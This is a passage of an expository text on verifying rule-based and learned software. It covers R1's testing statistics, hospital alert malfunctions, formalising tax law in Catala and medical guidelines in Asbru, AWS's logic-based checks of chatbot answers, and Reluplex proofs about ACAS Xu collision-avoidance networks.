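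Rushby blames the test, because nobody had settled on a standard beforehand and the experts turned out to disagree about how to configure some orders. Many of the orders were trivial, and nobody looked for difficult ones on which R1 might fail. The technicians who would use the layouts had too little say, and when finally asked, they had important things to explain about what a configuration needed.

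Digital also used the same 50 orders to improve R1 and to decide whether to accept it. If a program fails on an order and a programmer fixes it, rerunning that order shows that the fix works there, but gives little evidence of how the program will handle new orders. The remedy is to keep some test cases back until the program is finished.

### How much fifty successes would prove

Even a perfect result on 50 orders would have been weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose that a program fails on a fraction p of all cases. The chance that it passes n randomly chosen cases in a row is

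(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with n successes, we can set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, n successes in a row would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. Statisticians therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

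| Random cases without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

(For ten cases, the approximation 3/n would give 30 per cent, so the table uses the exact formula.)

If R1 had configured all 50 orders correctly, it could still have been failing on about one order in 17. To lower that upper limit on the failure rate to 1 per cent, Digital would have needed 300 orders without a mistake, which at an hour each would have taken its experts more than seven working weeks. A simple formula of the kind that Dawes and Corrigan studied can save time, where one exists. Rushby suggests running many cases through both the program and the formula, and asking experts mainly about those where the two disagree.

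The bound holds only if the program stays the same throughout the test, the cases are a random sample of those that arise in use, and the judges notice every failure. R1 changed after every batch, so only the last ten orders tested something close to the program Digital accepted. Ten successes would have been compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent, which happens to be close to the 24 per cent calculated from the later problem reports.

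Rushby calls it naive to have tested R1 on the latest orders, and doing so was a poor way to find gaps in R1's knowledge. If one order in 50 is of some difficult kind, a random sample of 50 has a 36 per cent chance of including none (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). But recent orders were a sensible choice for estimating how often R1 would fail in ordinary use, and unusually hard ones would have been misleading. MYCIN's ten cases were hard enough to reveal differences between a specialist and a student, but they can't be used to estimate how often doctors would accept MYCIN's advice about a typical patient. Developers need to run both kinds of test and report the results separately.

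### Rules that stop working after the test

Tests also go out of date. Many hospitals now use clinical decision support, software that shows doctors alerts and reminders as they use a patient's electronic record. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four cases at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in which alerts had stopped working properly. They estimated the effects by comparing the number of alerts with the number expected from normal periods.

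| Purpose of the alert | What went wrong | How long it lasted | Estimated effect | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid tests for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug | Another system changed the drug's code number | Over 3 years | 9,774 alerts missing | It failed during a demonstration |
| Lead tests for two-year-olds | Someone added two conditions to the rule, apparently by accident | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing | Researchers looked at graphs of all 201 alerts |
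| Many reminders throughout the system | Programmers tidied up some code during an upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | Users complained at once |
| Drugs to prevent blood clots in heart patients | A service that classified drugs failed after a restart | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Users complained almost at once |

(The same alert can appear several times for one patient, so these problems affected fewer patients than the figures suggest.)

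In the amiodarone case, the rule's medical content was correct. It suggested a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. But the rule identified amiodarone by its code, 40, and in November 2009 the hospital's record system changed this to 7099. Patients who were already taking the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients got the new code and no alerts, but the rule applied only after a year on the drug, so the change had no visible effect in the first year. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. A proof about the rule from before the change would still have been valid, but its assumption that code 40 identified every patient on amiodarone had become false.

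The anomaly checkers of the 1980s could, at least in principle, have caught the error in the rule about lead tests. The two added conditions, on the child's sex and whether the child smoked, had no values specified to match. The software treated such conditions as false, so the rule could never fire. The edit was missing from the hospital's manual record of changes, and the automatic log was faulty, so Wright and colleagues had to restore old backup tapes to find out what happened.

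In the fourth case, the rule treated missing information as false, much as under the closed-world assumption. When the classification service failed, it returned no drugs for the class that prevents clots. The rule therefore classified every patient as not taking one, and it recommended such drugs for heart patients who were already on them.

The two malfunctions that produced extra alerts came to light quickly because doctors noticed obvious errors, such as a reminder to order a mammogram for a two-month-old boy. The two that suppressed alerts lasted for years, because a doctor who sees no reminder has no reason to suspect one is missing. A hospital that relies on complaints will therefore tend to miss the failures that leave patients without care. Many hospitals do rely on them. Wright and colleagues surveyed 29 doctors in charge of hospital information systems, 27 of whom had encountered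 malfunctions. Twenty-four of the 29 had learned of malfunctions from users, and only 9 from continuing tests. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. The 29 had volunteered through a mailing list, so they may not be typical.

Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) later reported in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* that the same patterns recurred across organisations and record systems. In *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022) describe nine malfunctions involving the route by which a patient receives a drug. A common cause was a list of routes that included some by which the drug doesn't reach the rest of the body, so a rule could treat a skin cream like a tablet.

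Hospitals can detect some of these failures automatically. Wright and colleagues recommend retesting every rule, even those nobody meant to change, after any change to the rules or major software upgrade. They also recommend monitoring how often each alert appears, which might have revealed the missing lead tests within days.

Neither method would detect a change in medicine itself, although *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists new clinical recommendations among the causes of malfunctions. Suppose the bacteria in a hospital's area gradually become resistant to erythromycin. The antibiotic adviser would go on recommending it to patients with a penicillin allergy as often as before, and it would pass all its old tests because the expected answers would be out of date too. To find the problem, the hospital would have to ask specialists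 what they would now prescribe for recent cases, or check the rules whenever a medical body publishes a new guideline.

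## Turning laws, medical guidelines and policies into formal rules

A hospital that updates its antibiotic rules from a new guideline has one advantage over the engineers who built R1, because the guideline already describes what the program should do. Tax offices, benefit agencies and insurers have the same advantage, since laws and policies tell them how to decide each case. But these texts are in ordinary language, and a proof needs a formal specification, so somebody has to formalise them, which means translating them into a language with exact logical meaning. Engineers can then prove that a program follows the formal version, but not that the formal version matches the original, because the original has no exact meaning to compare it with.

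### A tax rule and its exception

*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes a programming language of the same name for "computational law", the part of the law, such as income tax and family benefits, that works like a calculation and requires little judgement. Programmers still often implement it incorrectly. For example, pay in the French military involves 174 different bonuses and supplements, and after three failed attempts to modernise the software, some military spouses received a payment of 3 cents.

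Their main example is section 121 of the US tax code, about the profit from selling a home. In shortened form, it contains this rule and exception:

- General rule: if the seller has owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the past five years, the first $250,000 of profit is free of tax.
- Exception: the limit is $500,000 for a married couple filing a joint return if at least one of them meets the ownership condition, both meet the residence condition, and neither has used the exemption for another sale in the past two years.

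Statutes usually put the general rule first and the exceptions later, sometimes many paragraphs later. In most programming languages the special cases have to come first, so a programmer has to rearrange the text, and a lawyer can then no longer compare the two paragraph by paragraph. A Catala program keeps the order of the statute. It includes the text of each paragraph, followed by the translation. For the limit on the exemption, the translation is roughly:

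definition gain_cap equals $250,000

exception definition gain_cap under condition paragraph_A_applies consequence equals $500,000

Merigoux and colleagues write the logical form of such a definition as

⟨e₁, …, eₙ | c :- v⟩

where e₁ to eₙ are the exceptions, c is the condition of the general rule and v is its value. The program works out the result like this:

1. It evaluates every exception.
2. If exactly one applies, it returns the value from that exception.
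3. If none applies and c is true, it returns v. If c is false, the definition gives no value.
4. If two or more apply, it stops and reports a conflict.

Suppose Ann and Bob are married and make a profit of $400,000 on a house that Ann has owned for three years. Both have lived there all that time, and neither has used the exemption before. The exception applies, so the limit is $500,000 and they pay no tax. If Bob had moved in only a year ago, he would fail the residence condition. Under a later paragraph, the couple's limit would then be the sum of the limits each would have if single, which is $250,000 for Ann and nothing for Bob. They would pay tax on the remaining $150,000.

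In default logic, a conclusion holds unless an exception applies, so learning one more fact can overturn it. Prolog was less suited to this kind of reasoning. When Kowalski and others translated the British Nationality Act into Prolog in 1986, they had trouble with negation and noted that the Act's rule on abandoned infants called for default reasoning.

If the programmer forgets the word "exception", Catala still accepts the program. Both definitions then apply to the first version of Ann and Bob's sale, and the program stops with an error. This is safer than choosing a limit arbitrarily, but nobody learns of the mistake until someone runs a case like this. Leaving out the exception altogether is worse, because the program would calculate a limit of $250,000 for every couple, and they would pay too much tax without any warning.

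### What lawyers and programmers found

Translating even the general rule required decisions. "Two years" could mean 730 days or two calendar years, which have 731 days if they include a 29 February. Catala has no built-in duration of a year, so whoever translates the rule has to look for an answer. A federal regulation sets a year at 365 days for this purpose. The translator also has to decide whether the two years of ownership must be the same as the two years of residence. The two periods can differ, so the program stores their dates separately.

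Merigoux and colleagues had a programmer and a lawyer make these decisions together while writing the code. They had interviewed staff at a large French administration where lawyers and programmers were meant to work separately. The lawyers wrote a detailed specification in plain French, and the programmers turned it into code, often without looking at the statute. But the specification was ambiguous, and programmers spent hours on the phone asking the lawyers what it meant. Working in pairs is also slow. In four two-hour sessions, the pairs translated about 15 per cent of section 121, including its main exceptions.

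They also translated all the rules for French family benefits, which come from 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various government orders. On their test cases, the program gave the same results as the official online simulator. They then compared the simulator's public source code line by line with their own translation and found that the simulator left out an exception, which the tests had not revealed. An income cap on the benefits does not apply to families with one child in France's overseas territories, but the simulator applied it to them. The simulator's developers corrected the mistake.

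Catala's compiler turns rules written in Catala into ordinary code. Using a proof assistant called F\*, Merigoux and colleagues proved that the compiler's most delicate step, translating rules with exceptions, preserves their meaning. The proof is 3,500 lines long and took one person-month, for a step that takes up about 100 lines of the compiler. It covers a simplified version of the language, and the researchers relied on reading the proved and real versions side by side to confirm that they match. The proof does not catch mistakes in the rules themselves, so if someone typed $25,000 instead of $250,000, the compiled program would use the wrong amount.

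A second lawyer might read a paragraph differently, and Catala cannot determine which reading is right. Formalisation can raise the question before anyone pays the wrong amount of tax, but the answer has to come from the legal system, for example from regulations or, in the end, the courts. Layman Allen, who proposed in 1956 that lawyers use symbolic logic to remove ambiguities from statutes, wrote that courts' filling of gaps in legislation "cannot and should not be entirely eliminated".

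### Two medical guidelines in Asbru

Medical guidelines leave more to judgement than tax law does. *Improving medical protocols by formal methods* (ten Teije, Marcos and colleagues, 2006) describes how a European project called Protocure tried to formalise two of them, the American Academy of Pediatrics' guideline on jaundice in healthy newborns and the Dutch general practitioners' guideline on type 2 diabetes. Both were well regarded and had appeared in peer-reviewed journals.

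The researchers first translated the guidelines into Asbru, a language for medical procedures. An Asbru program consists of plans, which can contain smaller plans. Each plan has a body, which says what to do, and may also have intentions and conditions. One of the plans for jaundice is intensive phototherapy, which uses light to reduce the amount of bilirubin in the baby's blood. Simplified, it contains:

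- Intention: bilirubin falls by at least 1 mg/dl within four to six hours.
- Condition for starting: bilirubin is at the level that calls for intensive phototherapy, or normal phototherapy has failed.
- Condition for stopping: bilirubin has not fallen after four hours.
- Body: prescribe intensive phototherapy.

The ten-page jaundice guideline became about 40 plans, which filled 18 pages. To write them, the researchers had to settle every detail that a computer would need, and they recorded each place where the guideline did not let them do so:

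| Guideline | Ambiguous | Incomplete | Inconsistent | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaundice | 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 4 | 38 | 0 | 2 |

The jaundice guideline used "jaundiced", "clinically jaundiced" and "clinically significant jaundice by medical judgement" without explaining whether they meant the same thing. Doctors were supposed to consider a "rapid" increase in bilirubin, but the guideline did not give a rate. It also applied only to healthy newborns, which excluded babies with jaundice in their first 24 hours, yet it recommended a blood test for those babies.

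A doctor would probably order the blood test without noticing a contradiction, and some vagueness may be useful. Ten Teije and colleagues accept that guideline writers may be ambiguous on purpose, to allow for differences between hospitals, but think they should then say so. The project also had a reason to count errors generously, because it planned to measure its success by the number it uncovered, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects.

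Three medical experts reviewed a selection of the problems. They did not think most of the problems with the jaundice guideline were clinically serious, though one expert objected that some of them indicated careless design. They considered about half of the diabetes guideline's problems very serious, and one extremely serious.

### What the proofs in KIV added

The researchers then translated the Asbru plans into the logic of KIV, the theorem prover that Fensel and Schönegge had used for diagnosis. They estimated that a program could do up to 80 per cent of this translation. The translation exposed mistakes in their plans and in the definition of Asbru, but they could not claim that it improved the guidelines. Most of what they learned about the guidelines came from translating them carefully, before they proved anything.

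One property they proved was the intention of intensive phototherapy, that bilirubin falls by at least 1 mg/dl between four and six hours after treatment starts. KIV found the proof automatically, in more than a thousand steps. The theorem applies only while the plan is active, and the plan stops if bilirubin fails to fall, so a guideline that recommended an ineffective treatment with the same stopping condition would also satisfy it. To prove that a treatment helps, researchers have to add medical knowledge about its effects, as others later did for the diabetes guideline.

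A second property came from an independent organisation's published criteria for good jaundice care. One criterion was that doctors should measure bilirubin at most once after phototherapy ends. The researchers used KIV to try to prove that the guideline's treatment plan guaranteed this, but found a counterexample. After phototherapy, the plan might keep a baby under observation for more than 24 hours. Since it also calls for a new measurement every 12 to 24 hours, the baby could have two measurements in that time.

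The proof succeeded after they added three assumptions:

1. Bilirubin is normal when phototherapy ends.
2. Observation lasts less than 24 hours.
3. Bilirubin is still normal after the observation.

Medical experts confirmed that these assumptions hold for most newborns with jaundice. The guideline's writers could therefore keep the treatment plan and add a note on when it might not meet the criterion. Careful reading of the guideline had not revealed the assumptions. The researchers discovered them by examining failed proofs, much as Fensel and Schönegge had.

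The work took more than a person-year and required a medical expert, a knowledge engineer and a formal methods specialist. Medical organisations at the time revised most guidelines only every five years, although medical knowledge was changing faster. Each revision would add to this work.

### Checking a chatbot against a policy

Few companies would spend a person-year formalizing their refund policy. If they want a language model to answer customers' questions about it, they usually put its text into the model's prompt, according to *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026). The model then interprets and applies the policy in one step, and nothing checks the result.

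AWS has sold an alternative since August 2025, called Automated Reasoning checks. It uses language models to translate both the policy and the chatbot's answers into logic, and a solver to compare them. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works:

1. A language model goes through the policy in sections and writes variables and rules for each. If a rule has invalid syntax, the model gets the error message and tries again.
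2. The service combines the sections and merges variables whose descriptions are similar.
3. People who know the policy can review, test and correct the rules. This step is optional.
4. When the chatbot answers a question, several language models separately translate the conversation into premises and conclusions, using the variables from the policy.
5. A solver checks whether the translations agree. By default all of them must, or the service reports that the translation is ambiguous.
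6. The solver checks each conclusion against the rules.

Let M be the rules, P the premises and C the conclusion. The main results are:

- Valid: M ∧ P ⊨ C, so the conclusion follows from the policy and the premises.
- Invalid: M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C, so they contradict the conclusion.
- Satisfiable: neither holds, so the conclusion could be true or false.

An and colleagues illustrate this with an invented park. Admission costs $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Senior visitors get 40 per cent off but pay a $10 fee to use the discount. Visitors can also buy credits in multiples of five. Each credit costs 60 cents and is worth $1 towards admission. Credits can cover at most half the price, and anyone who uses them gets a discount of at most 25 per cent. Finally, a federal tax of 10 per cent applies to "the final expense."

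A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers no. Without credits, she would pay $22.50 plus the $10 fee, or $35.75 with tax, which is 35 cents more than she has. With credits, the price is $28.13 plus the $10 fee, or $38.13, but she can cover $15 of it with credits that cost $9 and pay the remaining $23.13 in cash. She would spend $32.13, or $35.34 with tax, so she can get in. The service returns "satisfiable" and shows one case in which she gets in and another in which she doesn't. An and colleagues also tried two language models from 2025 without the solver, and both accepted the chatbot's answer.

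### What the figure of 99 per cent measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure of 99 per cent. An and colleagues report results in more detail for ConditionalQA-logic, a benchmark based on questions about British government policies. It had 1,131 answers that followed from the policy and 558 that did not. They compared their service with language models that judged the answers directly:

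| Method | Correct answers approved, out of 1,131 | Wrong answers approved, out of 558 | Share of approvals that were wrong | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's service, three translations that must agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% | 99.4% |
| AWS's service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% | 98.4% |
| Three language models that must agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% | 98.2% |
| One language model with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 7.3% | 97.1% |

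The service approved only 15 per cent of the correct answers. Its 99.4 per cent is its score for what An and colleagues call soundness. They use the word for a rate, 1 − r, rather than for the logical property. Here r is the number of wrong approvals divided by the number of all decisions, which is 10/1,689, or 0.6 per cent. A service that approved nothing would score 100 per cent on this measure.

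A customer who receives an approved answer would care more about the share of approvals that are wrong. The service did only slightly better on that measure than a language model acting as a judge. The share depends on how often the chatbot is wrong, and a third of the answers in the benchmark were wrong. If a chatbot instead gave 950 correct answers in 1,000, and the service approved correct and wrong answers at the same rates as before, it would approve about 142 correct answers and one wrong one. Fewer than 1 in 100 approvals would then be wrong, but the company would have to decide what to do with the roughly 857 unapproved answers.

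This trade-off may be reasonable for a bank that would rather send a customer to a human than give bad advice. An and colleagues designed the service for such cases and prioritized avoiding wrong approvals. Still, a "valid" result is weaker than the mathematical language suggests. Ten wrong answers passed the formal logic check. The logic was probably not at fault, because the solver examines only translations.

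### How a misread policy produces a valid answer

The park's sentence about tax is ambiguous. An and colleagues take "the final expense" to mean what the visitor spends, which is lower if she uses credits. A language model might translate it as the price of admission before credits. The tax would then be 10 per cent of $38.13, or $3.81, and the senior would pay $35.94 with the credits and the cash. She would pay more if she bought fewer credits, and $35.75 if she used none. No option costs $35.40 or less, so it would now follow from the rules that she cannot get in, and the service would report the chatbot's answer as valid.

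Every step of that proof would be correct. Asking three models to translate the conversation would not reveal an error in the rules either, because they would only translate the senior's question into the service's existing rules, not translate the policy again. All three would be right to translate it as "a senior with $35.40 in the low season cannot enter". Any error is in M, and only the park can say which reading of the policy it intended.

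A translation can also leave something out. AWS's documentation page *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the service may label the statement valid. AWS warns that a valid result covers only the parts of a text that the policy's variables can express. The service reports its findings but doesn't block anything itself, and the company's own software decides whether to show the answer to the customer.

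### Reading the translation

Someone who knows the policy can find misreadings most directly by reading the rules. AWS makes this easier by using fixed templates to turn the logic into stilted English, such as "if … then …" sentences. A language model could write more natural sentences, but it might describe a rule that is not there. The service also produces a report that links each rule to the sentences it came from, much as Catala keeps a statute next to its translation. This helps a reader notice an exception that has no rule.

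Experiments suggest that reading alone is an unreliable way to check a translation. Merigoux and colleagues gave 18 French law students with no programming experience a short introduction to Catala and a translation of the first paragraph of section 121, in which they had replaced a "less than or equal to" sign with "greater than or equal to". After a question-and-answer session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but five of them had not found the error. Merigoux and colleagues considered this very encouraging after a two-hour course, and the students were unfamiliar with American tax law.

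People review rules much more accurately when they can see what the rules imply. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) studied policies that control who can use which files and services in a company's cloud account. They built a tool that works out which requests a policy allows and summarises them in readable form. When people were tested on reviewing policy changes, the tool raised their accuracy on the hardest part from 39 to 93 per cent. Language models could not replace the tool, because their explanations of policies were fluent but too imprecise to rely on, and they could not write policies that reliably matched even their own explanations.

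### Testing the translation

Test questions also let people judge the consequences of the rules instead of the formulas. AWS offers two kinds. In the first, someone writes a question, an answer and the expected result. If the service returns a different result, the error could be in the rules or in the translation of the question. In the second, a solver uses the rules to generate a situation, and a reviewer judges whether it should be possible. No language model translates these situations, so if the reviewer objects to one, the rules must be wrong. In the park example, the solver might generate a situation in which a senior has $35.40 and cannot enter, and an employee who knows about credits could object.

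But tests reveal only errors that affect the cases people try. If someone translates section 121 and leaves out the exception for married couples, every test in which a couple makes a profit of $200,000 will still give the right answer, because the profit is below both limits. *LEANGUARD* (2026) cites research on detecting this sort of error, in which the translation is wrong but the solver gives the same verdict as for a correct one. Someone who misunderstood the policy while reviewing the rules will also probably write the same misunderstanding into the tests.

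Software can check some properties of formal rules without being told what the rules should do. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to turn instructions for AI agents into Cedar policies. A program rejects policies with invalid syntax, contradictions between rules, or rules that have no effect, which are mostly the anomalies that checkers looked for in the 1980s. The program cannot check whether the policies mean the same as the instructions, so the system uses a second language model to judge that. This judgement is a useful filter, but the second model might misread an instruction in the same way as the first.

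### Translating twice

Another option is to have two people or models translate the text separately and let a solver compare the results. Suppose a hospital guideline contains the sentence "Do not give penicillin to patients with an allergy or kidney disease without a specialist's approval." Let G mean that the patient gets penicillin, A that she is allergic, K that she has kidney disease and S that a specialist has approved. One translator thinks the approval covers both conditions, and the other thinks it covers only kidney disease:

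- G → S ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬K)
- G → ¬A ∧ (S ∨ ¬K)

The solver searches for a patient whom the two formulas treat differently and finds one who is allergic to penicillin but whose specialist has approved it. The first formula permits penicillin for this patient and the second does not, which reveals an ambiguity that nobody had noticed. A doctor can settle which translation to keep by deciding whether this patient should receive penicillin, without reading either formula.

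*NeuroSTAR* (2026) applies this idea to rules about the order of events, such as that a car must stop before it enters a junction. Several language models each propose a formula, a program finds sequences of events on which the formulas differ, and the models revise them until they agree. The system matched the reference formula for 96.4 per cent of sentences in one filtered benchmark and for 100 per cent in another. But the researchers had first removed 48.43 per cent of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. The scores therefore measure how well the models translate clear sentences, and a real law or guideline has many unclear ones. When the researchers tried translating driving law, the main obstacle was vocabulary. Translating "Give way to cars on the roundabout", for example, first requires a definition of when a car counts as being on it.

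Agreement is good evidence only if the translators tend to make different mistakes. In AWS's benchmark, the service approved 27 of 558 wrong answers, or about 5 per cent, when it used a single translation. If three translators made such mistakes independently, all three would be wrong together on about one in 9,000 wrong answers, but this happened on ten of the 558. The remaining errors must often have had a common cause, such as confusing wording, a mistake in the rules that all three translators used, or a wrong label in the benchmark. Requiring agreement also reduced correct approvals by nearly half, from 317 to 169.

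*Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a language model that made the same mistake in all four of its attempts to translate a question into logic. The question was whether more people are related to Genghis Khan or to Julius Caesar. One attempt assumed that Genghis Khan had at least a million relatives and Caesar at most 500,000, and another assumed that Genghis Khan had 16 and Caesar had 1. The four versions looked different, but each included the statement that Genghis Khan had more relatives, which was what the solver was supposed to determine. Comparing the solver's verdicts would have shown that the four translations agreed.

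## Verifying systems whose knowledge is learned from data

When a program learns from examples, nobody has to translate a text into rules, but there are also no rules to read. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, numbers that a training program adjusts gradually until the network's answers fit the examples.

A network resembles a knowledge-based program in that the same general-purpose code can run any network, with the weights kept in a separate file. A tiny network could hold the temperature equation, C = (F − 32) × 5/9, as two numbers, 0.556 and −17.8, because the equation is roughly C = 0.556F − 17.8. A physicist could check both numbers. But a useful network has thousands or billions of weights, and a single weight is not a statement about anything. A pharmacist can't correct one, and an anomaly checker has no rules to compare, so engineers can only examine how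 the whole network behaves.

### System, environment and property

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe what a verifier needs before it can answer a question like that:

- S, a model of the system
- E, a model of the system's environment
- Φ, the property that should hold

The verifier determines whether S satisfies Φ in E and usually returns a counterexample if S does not. E corresponds to W in Jackson and Zave's formula, and Φ to R. But S here stands for the system itself, including its weights, whereas in their formula it stands for the specification.

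Learning makes the system model S, the environment model E and the specification Φ harder to write down. Seshia and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic. Engineers may be unable to list everything in the traffic that matters, let alone describe how it behaves, so they would lack a good E. To write Φ, they would have to define what it means to recognise a person correctly. If the car keeps learning while people use it, S keeps changing, and a proof about earlier weights may not apply to the current ones.

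Aircraft collision avoidance escapes most of these difficulties, which is why researchers have been able to prove things about it.

### The table that 45 networks replaced

ACAS Xu is a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reluplex* that its developers first used a table that linked sensor measurements to turning advice. The table took up more than 2 GB, and there was concern that certified aircraft hardware would not have enough memory for it. The developers therefore tried replacing it with neural networks, and ended up with 45 that together need less than 3 MB.

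The system has seven inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder, in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder, as an angle from the aircraft's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading, also relative to the aircraft's own
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second
- τ, the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height
- the previous advisory

The system chooses among five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The developers trained a separate network for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories, 45 in all. Each network takes the other five inputs and scores each advisory, and the system issues the one with the *lowest* score.

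These networks are very small by current standards. Each has 300 nodes in six layers of 50, with about 13,300 parameters. All 45 networks together have about 600,000 parameters, which take up 2.4 MB at four bytes each.

A program can check every entry in a table because the number of entries is finite, but a network also produces outputs for the infinitely many points between those entries. Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that no number of tests can rule out a bad output at some point between those tested.

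### Two properties in words and symbols

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the networks should have. The first concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft. In that case the score for "clear of conflict" should not be too high:

if ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60, then score(clear of conflict) ≤ 1,500.

The third concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The network should not then advise that no turn is needed:

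if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then score(clear of conflict) is not the lowest score.

(The angles are in radians, so a ψ of about 3.14 means that the aircraft are flying in opposite directions.)

People could write these properties because every symbol in them has a physical meaning. A distance of 1,500 feet, for example, is the same quantity to a pilot or a programmer as it is in a formal proof. There are also only five possible outputs. The designers understood the geometry of two aircraft approaching each other, so they knew some of the right answers before anyone trained a network.

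The properties are still modest. In the third, the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they would meet in less than a second. A turn of 3 degrees per second, the strongest the system can advise, would hardly help by then. The property is a good test of whether a network has learned something sensible, but it doesn't cover an intruder at 1,900 feet, so a network could classify that situation as clear without violating it.

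The ten properties also don't describe how aircraft move after receiving the advice, so they leave out E and concern S alone. Katz and colleagues thought it would be interesting to combine their method with earlier work on the table to verify that an aircraft that follows the networks' advice avoids collisions.

### How Reluplex searches for a counterexample

Each node in these networks adds up its inputs, multiplied by weights, and then applies a function called ReLU. This leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero:

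ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

A node is active if it passes its number on and inactive if it outputs zero. Once we know which nodes are active, the rest of the network is linear arithmetic, which computers handle well.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x and two nodes. Its output is

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

Suppose we want to prove that the output is at least 2 whenever x is between 2 and 3. A verifier looks for a counterexample, meaning an x in that range with an output below 2. Because x is positive, the first node must be active and the second inactive. The output is therefore x − 0 = x, which is not below 2. There is no counterexample, so the property holds. (The output in fact always equals the input, though nothing in the weights says so.)

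Two nodes can be active or inactive in four combinations, and the range of x ruled out three of them. With 300 nodes there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every network is unlikely to exist.

Their program, Reluplex, delays choosing between the combinations as long as possible. It starts with values that may break the ReLU rule at some nodes, so that a node might receive −3 and output 1. It then repairs these nodes one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, one with a node active and one with it inactive, only once that node has needed repair five times. Each split narrows the range of values at other nodes, which often settles whether they are active. Katz and colleagues found that they often had to split on only about a tenth of the nodes.

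### What the 2017 proofs found

The table gives the results for all ten properties. Some apply to many networks and others to just one.

| Property | Networks tested | Proved | Violated | Ran out of time | Hours for the completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, slow intruder: "clear" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| 2. Distant, slow intruder: "clear" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
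| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, moving away: never "clear" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
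| 9. Intruder near after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The two properties that failed had different consequences. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but people later decided that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so an aircraft already told to turn may be told to keep turning even when the intruder is far away. In this case the specification was wrong, like Smith's first specification of a factoring program.

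When checking property 8, Reluplex found an input for which the network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. They could tell that the network was wrong because they still had the table. Most networks learn from scattered examples, so when a network violates a property, there is no complete set of right answers to consult.

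### What verifiers could do by 2026

Since 2020, researchers have held a yearly competition between programs that verify neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from July 2026. The ACAS Xu networks are still among the tests. The organisers now apply properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks. Together with the other six properties, this makes 186 questions, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. Three of the thirteen competing programs answered every question, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47. In 2017, proofs of property 1 took more than two and a half hours each on average.

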